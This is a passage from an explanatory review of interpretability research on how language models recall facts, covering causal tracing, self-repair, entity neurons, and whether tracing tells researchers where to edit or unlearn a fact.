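| Put it in every layer | 63.0% | 38.1% | 37.4% | 21.4% |

Overwriting the name's finished state almost always makes the model lose the answer. This is strong evidence that later tokens read that state after the path ends, although the new state comes from another name, such as Bill Gates, and so also supplies a competing answer. The finished state alone is sufficient for only about half of the primary paths. The others also require the right states at intermediate layers of the path. For those facts, a trace that restores one state at a time would understate how much the name matters.

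Some of those intermediate layers pass information about the entity directly to later tokens. At least one layer had to do so in 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's. In about 15% of all paths, this happened as early as layer 0. This surprised Hochman and colleagues, who did not expect the model to have computed the attribute by then.

The path therefore can't be a list of the places where the fact is stored. A layer may be on it because its weights supply part of the answer, because it helps to identify Merkel, or because it puts the hidden state at her name into a form that later layers can use. Each step is a whole layer, with both its attention and its MLP, so the search can't separate their contributions. Locking doesn't establish where the fact is stored either, because it stops further processing only at the name. The final token still runs through all its layers, and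 some of the retrieval could happen there.

Hochman and colleagues tested whether the paths contain an explicit record of the entity's identity. They inserted states from each path into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model could write the entity's full name from any of them. It could do so for only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. This suggests that the model can recall a fact without first forming a state from which it could write the name, although its states may identify the entity in some other form.

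### How far to trust the alternative paths

The search is greedy and covers only two upper limits, so it can miss valid paths. Hochman and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of redundancy as a lower bound.

The depth of the alternative paths depends on what goes into the skipped layers. In a second version of the experiment, these layers received the latest state from the path itself, so no misleading information came from the other prompt. The number of steps hardly changed. The primary paths also ended at nearly the same layers, which is unsurprising because the search had the same kind of upper limit. But the average endpoint of the alternative paths moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that, in the first version, the wrong person's states had forced the model to compute the answer earlier to override them. Their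 finding that a fact takes several steps is therefore more robust than any claim about which layers the alternative paths use.

A more basic problem is that the experiment forces the name through a route and finds that the route works, which doesn't show that the model uses that route when nobody interferes. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge this and say the deeper paths may be leftovers from training. The alternative routes are therefore good evidence of what the weights can do, but much weaker evidence of how the model normally answers.

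### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes one component of a network, later components often partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this on CounterFact prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit. Its total effect is how far the logit falls when they replace that output with one from another prompt and let later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also damage whatever depends on it. At the middle layers, where later layers compensated most, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the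 leading answer's logit lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair in several model families, on ordinary text and after removing single attention heads. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes later components overcorrected, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits, so if removing a head shrinks the stream, the division amplifies everything that remains.

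Researchers disagree about whether the compensating parts are inactive until another part fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe them as dormant backups. When GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task, removing the three main name-mover heads lowers its margin for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Gong and colleagues found these backups by measuring how much more each head mattered after the three main heads were removed. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on measures such as its activation and the effect of removing it alone from an intact model.

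Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating parts are counterweights, which oppose a signal all the time and relax when it weakens. They had four models judge statements as true or false. In each model they adjusted one or two important neurons in steps, from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral one (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite kind of statement (λ = −1). Within this range, a later component's contribution E followed a straight line:

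E(λ) = own + γλ

A backup that switches on after a failure would give a flat line and then a rise. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as expected of a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Judging a statement is also a different task from recalling a fact. But Ahmad and colleagues also found seven counterweights among the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 small circuit that Gong and colleagues used.

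### What self-repair does to a trace

Both kinds of compensation can mislead an experimenter, but in different ways. Suppose a component adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" and a later counterweight subtracts half of whatever the component adds. The score is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, where neither part contributes anything. Restoring the component in the corrupted run raises the score only to 2, because the counterweight then subtracts 2. Removing the component from the clean run lowers the score to 0. Both tests give an effect of 2, half of the component's direct contribution. Restoring only the counterweight's clean output in the corrupted run lowers the score to −2, which makes the counterweight look like an obstacle to recall.

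The two tests give different results when the backup is dormant. Suppose the main component again adds 4, and the backup adds 3 only if the main component fails. Removing the main component from a clean run lowers the score by only 1 point, because the backup makes up the other 3. In a traced run, the backup can't look up the fact from the garbled name, so restoring the main component recovers all 4 points. Neither test detects the backup itself, because its output in a clean run is 0.

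Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related mechanism that operates even without an intervention. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes supplied part of it. This would make a single layer look less important whether its output is restored or removed, and it could be one reason to restore several layers together. But it can't explain why Meng and colleagues needed to restore windows of layers, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the effect.

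It is still unclear how much self-repair affects the early site. The recall study by McGrath and colleagues, like most of the other work, measured compensation at the final token, while the early site is at the subject tokens. The closest evidence for those tokens is the alternative paths described by Hochman and colleagues, which show only that other layers can fill the early site's role when forced to.

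### Neurons for particular entities

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, an April 2026 study, seems at first to point the other way. It looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one entity, whatever the question about it. For each of 200 popular entities, the experimenters used prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same under most misspellings of his name, as did the one for Paris when the name was written in several scripts.

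The experimenters then multiplied a neuron's activation by a negative number. This is a harsher test than removal, because it adds the reverse of the neuron's usual output to the stream. With a multiplier of −3, a score for how well the model recalled facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. By the experimenters' criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had this kind of selective effect.

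In the opposite test, the experimenters replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that token the average state of many entities, and activated the named entity's neuron there. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when a different entity's neuron was activated. The experimenters chose the strength of activation separately for each entity, which probably inflates the result but is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

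A single neuron can thus strongly control what the model recalls about someone, but this doesn't show that the neuron contains the facts. It writes the same vector, at varying strength, for every question, so later components still have to produce a spouse for one question and a birthplace for another. The study describes the neurons as giving access to "distributed factual circuits". Some neurons are also shared between related entities, such as Troy and Helen of Troy, or Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

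So the two findings don't conflict as they stand. The neuron helps identify the person the prompt is about, while Hochman and colleagues' paths include all the processing needed at the name before the model can answer one question about that person. The work of the first layers on a path may include identifying the person.

The evidence for entity neurons and the evidence for several recall paths would conflict if an entity's neuron were the only way to reach its facts, because some paths skip early layers and could bypass the layer that contains it. The results don't show whether it is the only way, since they come from different models. The evidence for entity neurons is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the two models that Hochman and colleagues used. In Llama 3.1 8B, 40 neurons passed the suppression test, but only 5 of them passed the activation test. A direct test would be to suppress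 Obama's neuron in Qwen2.5-7B and then send his name along a path that skips the neuron's layer. If the model still recalled his wife's name, the routes would be separate from the start. If it didn't, they would probably share an early step.

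## Does tracing show where to edit or erase a fact?

Tracing is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to overwrite a particular fact. Hase and colleagues showed this for GPT-J by comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time. It is harder to judge whether tracing helps to erase facts, because the main studies of erasure look for facts in different ways and test for different kinds of forgetting.

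### 652 facts and nine layers

Meng and colleagues had shown only that tracing and editing agree on average. This can be true even if tracing a single fact doesn't show where to edit it.

For their fact-by-fact comparison, Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts (32.6%) whose prompts GPT-J completed correctly, meaning that the true object appeared within the first 36 tokens of its continuation. They traced MLP outputs in windows of five layers and kept the highest value across tokens at each layer. This gave each fact a single curve across the 28 layers, showing the fraction of the lost probability that was recovered.

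They then used ROME to give each fact a false object, editing at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 in turn. Their main measure of success was

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false object. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97 / 0.98, or 0.99.

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, and Hase and colleagues treat layers 4 to 9 as the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. For many facts, the tracing curve peaked outside that range, especially at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. The window size accounts for some of this spread. A window centred on layer 1 has few layers below it to restore, so a wide window favours layer 5 over the first four layers, and a narrower one moves peaks towards both ends of the network. This effect can't explain the peaks at layers 16 to 20, which are far from both ends.

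ROME's results suggest that tracing doesn't show where to edit a fact. If it did, a fact whose tracing effect peaks at layer 18 should be hard to change at layer 6, but ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%. The score was above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

### What the regression measures

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were therefore, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to 0.

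Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much the tracing effect helps to predict an edit's score. With no information about an edit, the best guess is the average score of all edits. Anyone who knows the layer can guess that layer's average instead, which should reduce the errors. R², or the share of variance explained, is the proportion by which the total squared error falls.

In an invented example, two edits at layer 6 score 1.0 and 0.9, and two at layer 28 score 0.1 and 0.0. Guessing the overall average of 0.5 for every edit gives a total squared error of 0.82. Guessing each layer's average instead, 0.95 or 0.05, reduces the total to 0.01, so the layer explains about 99% of the variance. The remaining 1% could only be explained by differences between the facts, and a fact's own trace might help explain that part.

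In the real data, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. A regression that used both, and allowed the influence of tracing to differ from layer to layer, explained 94.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points more than layer alone.

### Five editing problems

Tracing starts from a garbled prompt and measures the recovery of the true answer, whereas standard editing with ROME starts from a clean prompt and installs a false one. Their results might agree if the editing task were more like tracing, so Hase and colleagues tested five tasks, shown below with their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

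| Problem | What the edit should do | ROME: layer only → with tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer only → with tracing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | Make likely whatever the model answers when the name is garbled | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
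| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely than it already is | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even though the name is garbled | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

(All values are percentages of the variance in rewrite scores.)

Fine-tuning here means ordinary gradient training with a limit on how far any weight can move. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a single layer, and a version of MEMIT that spreads each edit over five layers. Across all twenty combinations of problem and method, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Matching the number of edited layers to the number restored in the trace made no real difference.

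The largest gain came from fact forcing, which has no practical use but is the editing problem most similar to tracing. It uses the same noised input and also tries to raise the probability of the true answer. Hase and colleagues attribute the relationship to the noised input, because the other problems gave similar results whether the edit raised or lowered a probability, and whichever answer it targeted.

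Tracing's gain of 3.2 points is about 9% of the 36.6% of variance that the layer had left unexplained, so it is not entirely trivial. But someone choosing where to edit would still do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

The relationship isn't stronger, even though the input and the goal are the same, probably because tracing restores the activations from the clean run, whereas fine-tuning can use any change to the weights that produces "Spain". Fine-tuning doesn't have to recreate the clean activations, so it doesn't need the layers where they are most useful. ROME gained only 0.3 points on the same problem, so matching the input isn't enough to make an editing method work best at the layers tracing identifies.

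### Is there anything left to predict?

One objection to the error-injection result is that if edits succeed almost everywhere, there are hardly any failures for tracing to predict. The objection has force, because most of the 94.7% reflects the failure of edits at layer 28, the last layer. The figure therefore doesn't show that the choice among the other layers matters much. If the other eight layers all scored 0.98 and layer 28 scored 0, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.31, close to the roughly 0.32 implied by the regression errors that Hase and colleagues publish.

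But edit scores are also only weakly related to tracing results where the scores vary more. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer, the choice of layer explained 76% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding tracing results explained only another 0.2 percentage points. When they tested ROME's edits on paraphrases of the prompt, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding tracing results raised this to 30.3%. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, neither predictor explained more than about 1%.

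Even the gain in R² for paraphrases doesn't justify using the trace to choose where to edit, because R² doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the original prompt, paraphrases and neighbours, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most of the layers, so edits tended to score slightly worse where the tracing effect was stronger.

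Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much choosing a separate layer for each fact could improve editing. Using a more stable variant of ROME, they edited each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best across the whole dataset. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 98.7% and the individually chosen layers 100%, so even a perfect tracing method could have gained only 1.3 percentage points. The comparison also favours the individually chosen layers, because picking the best of many results after the fact rewards luck.

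There was more to gain from choosing layers individually on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text. In GPT-2 XL, individually chosen layers scored 89.0%, the best fixed layer 82.6%, and layers chosen by tracing 68.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the scores were 93.0%, 85.4% and 68.2%. Layers chosen by tracing therefore did much worse than the best fixed layer in both models. Datta and colleagues picked the fixed layers using the test data, which inflates their scores, but they also report that a layer chosen on one dataset usually works well on others.

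### Robustness checks and limits

Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison in several other ways:

- In GPT-2 XL, with windows of ten layers, the results were very similar, and tracing added at most about 2 points, again for fact forcing.
- On ZSRE, a dataset of questions rather than sentences to complete, the layer explained 79.5% of the variance in rewrite scores and the tracing effect 4.2%.
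- Using only the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edits, gave no positive correlation at any layer of GPT-J.
- Using raw changes in probability, as Meng and colleagues had done, gave a correlation of −0.006 at layer 6.
- Setting MLP outputs to zero in a clean run, instead of restoring them in a corrupted one, predicted edit success no better.

They also considered whether tracing fails because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact. They picked out 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, the layer explained 92.7% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9%.

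The study covers short English prompts about simple relations and two models, neither with more than 6 billion parameters. It tests MLP layers but not attention, and in GPT-J it tests only nine of the 28 layers. Hase and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently.

### What the average map is still good for

The fact-by-fact results don't settle whether an averaged map can suggest a reasonable place to start, but it does seem to help with the choice of token. ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, as the averaged trace suggests. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules, expressed as formulas, descriptions and individual instances, in GPT-J and three newer models from the Qwen and Llama families. In all four, the effects were strongest at the last subject token. But in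 GPT-J the layer depended on the form of the rule, with peaks at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and at layers 13 to 15 for instances.

Hase and colleagues accept that the evidence about tokens holds on average but note that nobody had tested it on individual facts. Such a test could also rule out the choice of layer as an explanation.

For layers, the average map is a less dependable guide. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It ranked groups of layers by their tracing effects and by how well edits worked there. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Two other methods of finding important layers agreed with tracing at 0.98 in Dream, so the localisation itself wasn't the weak point. Edits kept working at layers where the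 tracing effect had faded.

Developers of editing methods still use tracing to pick layers. *Moir* (2026) describes a method that edits whichever run of adjacent layers has the largest total tracing effect. Tracing has to be repeated for each version of a model, since instruction tuning moved the peak effect in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. *Circuit-Diff* used the severing test to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also compared eight candidate bands by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. This comparison is a better basis for choosing layers because it directly measures how well editing works in each band.

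Tracing can look more useful than it is when it is compared with a poor alternative. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared edits at layers chosen by tracing with edits at the last three layers of Gemma 3. The traced layers did better on four of five measures, but on three of those four by less than half a percentage point. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, given how badly edits at the last layer of GPT-J worked.

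The best layer to edit also depends on which side effects are counted. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit disturbed the model's general description of a subject. They sampled continuations of prompts like "The Space Needle is a" before the edit, then measured how probable those continuations were under the edited model. Later layers generally did better on this test, while earlier layers did better on most of the other measures. Including the test in the overall score reduced the differences between layers and moved the best results towards the middle of the network.

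### Why erasure is a harder test

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer may override the others. They admit this would be surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers around badly damages a transformer. A similar mismatch between tracing and editing would arise if the model could recall a fact by several routes. Under either explanation, an edit only has to make the new answer outweigh the old one, so it can succeed without erasing the old fact.

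Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular information, such as a person's private details, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If an edit only hides the information, another prompt or a little further training may bring it back. So the location of a fact might matter more for unlearning than for overwriting.

In the fact-erasure experiment in GPT-J, tracing added at most 0.3 points, whichever editing method Hase and colleagues used. This doesn't settle whether tracing shows where to erase a fact, because their score measured how far the probability of the true answer fell on the original prompt. That probability can fall a long way while the information stays in the weights.

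*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified parameter vectors that encode concrete concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them during inference. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

### Editing where the model looks facts up

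Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that it matters which of two kinds of localisation is used. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. Fact-lookup localisation looks for the MLPs that add the relevant attribute to the subject's representation, before other components extract it to produce an answer. They worry that output tracing favours the extraction stage, where an edit could block one way of reporting a fact but leave the fact available in other ways.

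Guo and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on facts about which sport an athlete plays, and on CounterFact. For the sports facts, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the model's hidden states. The probes became much more accurate between about layers 2 and 8, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then the MLPs with the largest effect through those components.

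They fine-tuned only the selected components, matching the number of parameters across most methods. All the methods worked about equally well on the prompt format used in training, but they differed when the question changed to multiple choice. In a task that assigned athletes to the wrong sport, edits to the lookup MLPs carried over to the new format better than the others by more than 40 percentage points.

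Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs.

A separate experiment tried to make the models forget every basketball player's sport. The table shows how often they still gave the right answer.

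| Weights updated | Basketball players, original format | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Chosen by attribution patching (a fast approximation of patching) | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
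| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

The results in the table count against causal tracing. Updating the components it selected worked less well than updating the whole model in both formats, and about as badly as updating random components in multiple choice. It is less clear how much targeting the lookup MLPs helped. Guessing among four sports would give 25% accuracy, and updating all the MLPs or the whole model already brought accuracy close to or below that level. A further drop to 11% may mean that the model has learned to avoid the word "basketball", not that it has forgotten more. Targeting the lookup MLPs also did best in the retraining test, but updating the whole model, all the MLPs or random components was competitive. Retraining after the CounterFact edits recovered no more than 7% with any method, so that test showed little difference between them.

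Guo and colleagues also used probes to show that the original sport remained readable in the early layers after edits guided by output tracing. This is evidence that the information was still there. But editing late layers can't change the hidden states in earlier layers, so the test was bound to favour a method that edits the layers where the sport first becomes readable.

Their explanation for the failure of causal tracing fits some models better than others. In Gemma-7B, tracing mainly picked late MLPs, but in Gemma-2-9B it also picked some of the early MLPs in the lookup stage. They also trained an edit for CounterFact that set selected weights to zero. The version guided by causal tracing removed 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLPs, only slightly more than the 0.13% it removed in the lookup MLPs.

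### Editing the weights known to hold the fact

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They first tested three existing methods for choosing which weights to update, none of them causal tracing, on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors. All three gave a worse trade-off between forgetting and retention than updating the same number of randomly chosen weights.

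Such methods may fail because they pick the wrong weights, or because picking the right weights doesn't help. To find out which, Lee and colleagues planted facts in a known place:

1. They trained the whole model on the facts it should keep.
2. They chose a random 10% of the MLP value vectors (the vectors that an MLP adds together to form its output) and trained only those on the facts to be forgotten later.
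3. They ran unlearning twice from the resulting model, once on those value vectors and once on a different random 10%.

The first unlearning run has perfect knowledge of where training put the facts. If location matters, it should clearly beat the second.

Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the known region and the random one in any of sixteen comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two scores. The known region came out ahead in nine comparisons and the random one in seven. One score summarised the trade-off between forgetting and retention over the whole unlearning process, and the other measured forgetting at the point where the model's general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its original level. With only five random seeds per comparison, the study could have missed a small benefit, but on the first score the average difference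 between the regions never exceeded 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then tried a more direct form of unlearning, which trained each layer's MLP to reproduce its outputs from before the model learned the facts to be forgotten. Updating the random region worked about as well as updating the known one. Other parts of the network could apparently compensate for the planted facts, much as an edit to one layer of GPT-J can override a fact stored in another.

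### Method, goal or evaluation?

Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from how they evaluated the models. On ordinary prompts, Guo and colleagues also found little difference between localisation methods. The advantage of the lookup MLPs appeared when they changed the question format or retrained the model, whereas both of Lee and colleagues' scores measure the model's behaviour straight after unlearning.

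The two studies also differ in what "location" means. Guo and colleagues compared components at different depths, which do different jobs. Lee and colleagues picked both of their regions at random from the whole network, so each region had value vectors in essentially every layer. Their experiment tests whether the choice of vectors to update matters when the depth is the same. It can't show whether early layers are better than late ones, so their result is compatible with a benefit from choosing the right stage of recall.

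Whether the goal is to replace the true answer or remove it seems to matter least. Most of the experiments by Guo and colleagues replaced it with a false one, while Lee and colleagues tried to remove it. But the basketball experiment tested removal and gave the same ranking of lookup and tracing.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearned information returns when its location in the model is known. They planted personal details of invented people in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into groups and let texts about each group change only a random 5% of the eligible weights. An "oracle" method then unlearned the details by updating only the weights that had received them. To test this method, they trained the models to answer questions about other people's details and counted how many of 100 forgotten people's details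 came back within 200 attempts.

The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO, the strongest existing method tested, made the model forget almost as well at first, but leaked more addresses after the extra training. SimNPO scored 0.515 on a measure of how precisely it targeted the right weights, barely above the 0.5 that means no preference for them. The oracle scored 0.915.

This suggests that location can matter for lasting erasure even when it makes little difference to immediate forgetting. But for numerical details, such as phone numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle. The two methods also used different training objectives, so a fairer test of location would run the oracle's objective on an equally large random set of weights, as Lee and colleagues did with their objective.

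Even when a fact is located correctly, its location may not be the best place to intervene. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted 36 facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's main weights or in LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a model. Given one fact stored in each, their locator correctly distinguished the two about 98% of the time. Yet unlearning worked better in the place where the fact was stored for only 17 of the 36. Updating the adapters worked better for 35 of them, so which part was updated mattered far more than where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues had found the same pattern with layers.

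Qian and colleagues also compared several methods of choosing which MLP weights to update when unlearning facts about fictitious authors. In their results, choosing at random worked better than using a storage score or activation patching, under both unlearning objectives they used.

None of these studies gives a reason to use causal tracing to choose which weights to edit for erasure. Guo and colleagues tested it directly and found it worse than updating the whole model, and their positive result depends on a different way of finding the lookup stage. To separate the remaining explanations, an experimenter could plant facts at a known depth and run the same unlearning objective on four sets of weights of equal size: the ones that hold the facts, random ones in the same layers, random ones in other layers, and ones chosen by tracing. Retraining each model afterwards would show whether lasting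 forgetting depends on choosing the right weights, the right depth or neither.

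## Does a successful edit prove that the fact was stored there?

A successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made, because an edit can succeed at a place that played no part in recalling the original fact. When Lee and colleagues planted facts in known weights, unlearning worked about as well on random weights as on the weights that held the facts. Hase and colleagues found that ROME can overwrite a fact at almost any layer of GPT-J. Later work on interventions inside models explains how this can happen. Edited models also behave in ways that suggest the old fact can survive a successful edit.

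### The comparison the inference needs

The inference goes like this. Rewriting the MLP at layer 18 moved the Space Needle to another city, so layer 18 must have held the old one. That only follows if the same edit would have failed at a layer that didn't hold the city, and one successful edit can't show that. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

P(edit succeeds | the layer stores the fact) / P(edit succeeds | the layer doesn't store it)

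In GPT-J, ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. We can treat these scores as rough success rates and assume that layer 6 stores the facts and the other layers don't. Leaving out the last layer, an edit is then at most about 1.03 times (0.99 / 0.96) as likely to succeed at a layer that stores the fact as at one that doesn't. A ratio of 1 would mean that success is no evidence of storage. Someone who gave layer 6 a 25% chance of holding a particular fact should raise that to about 26% after seeing the edit succeed.

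Meng and colleagues compared edits across the layers of GPT-2 XL and found that they generalised best at layer 18. This is better evidence than a single successful edit, but it tests the editing method as well as the location. Perhaps equally good edits exist at other layers and ROME is bad at finding them.

### The best possible edit at a random place

Removing that ambiguity requires comparing the best possible edit at each place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a way to do this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They edited the model's internal representations to change a general behaviour rather than a stored fact, but they tested the same inference, that if an edit at one place changes a behaviour, the behaviour is located there.

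They started from an existing method called inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each attention head's output to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model is writing, the method adds to each selected head's output a vector pointing from that head's average output on false answers towards its average on truthful ones. The test questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

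As a first control, Wang and Veitch drew 16 heads at random, applied the same method, and repeated this 16 times. The random heads did far worse than the selected ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) and often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Taken alone, this result suggests that the 16 selected heads were special.

However, the same activations had been used both to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. If a head's probe is poor, its vector may be mostly noise, so the method could fail at that head even if a better edit would work there. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits directly. They paired truthful and false answers to each question and used a standard preference-training objective, which raises the probability of the truthful answer relative to the false one. In each layer, the edit has the form

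new stream = old stream + (a · o) Σ W_h b_h

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix that carries head h's output into the residual stream. Training determines a, which sets the strength of the edit for each input, and b_h, which sets its direction within head h. To confine the edit to chosen heads, they fixed b_h at zero for all the others. As an upper benchmark, they trained the same kind of update with no restriction on heads.

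With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as the unrestricted update. But sets of 16 random heads often did just as well, including the same sets that had failed with the simpler method. Without that comparison, the result for the selected heads would have been about the strongest evidence for localisation that editing could give.

Editing sixteen heads might leave enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so they also tried 24 single heads, chosen at random. Five of them matched the unrestricted update, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. If five different heads can each control truthfulness this well, a successful edit to one of them doesn't show that the model represents truthfulness there.

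Three details limit this result. The other 19 heads did not match the unrestricted update, so location still made some difference. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank given answers. Finally, the restriction applies only to b, which determines what the edit writes. The strength a · o can depend on every head in the layer, so a "single-head" edit may still use information from other heads.

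ROME's peak at layer 18 may reflect the editing method rather than where the fact is stored. Wang and Veitch found that a large difference between locations disappeared when they improved the edit, and we can't tell from ROME's scores alone whether the same would happen here.

### How a patch can open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an intervention can work at a place the model doesn't use. They study a finer kind of activation patching, which replaces an activation's value along one direction and leaves the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, h the activation in the current run and h′ the activation in the other run, then

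patched h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs a weighted sum of them:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The network copies its input to its output, and only the third value, h₃, carries the input there. The first, h₁, varies with the input but has a weight of 0, so it is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, has a weight of 2 but is always 0, so it is dormant.

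We now run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5. This direction points equally along h₁ and h₂ and has no h₃ component. The activation along v is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second, a difference of 4/√2. Multiplying this by v gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched hidden layer is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5.

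| What the patch replaces | Hidden layer | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Only the direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch along v works because the disconnected value h₁ changes with the input and the dormant value h₂ can change the output. Moving along v turns a change in h₁ into a change in h₂, which never happens when the network runs normally. If we think of h₁ and h₂ as an MLP and h₃ as the route around it, replacing one direction inside the MLP controls the output even though replacing the whole MLP has no effect.

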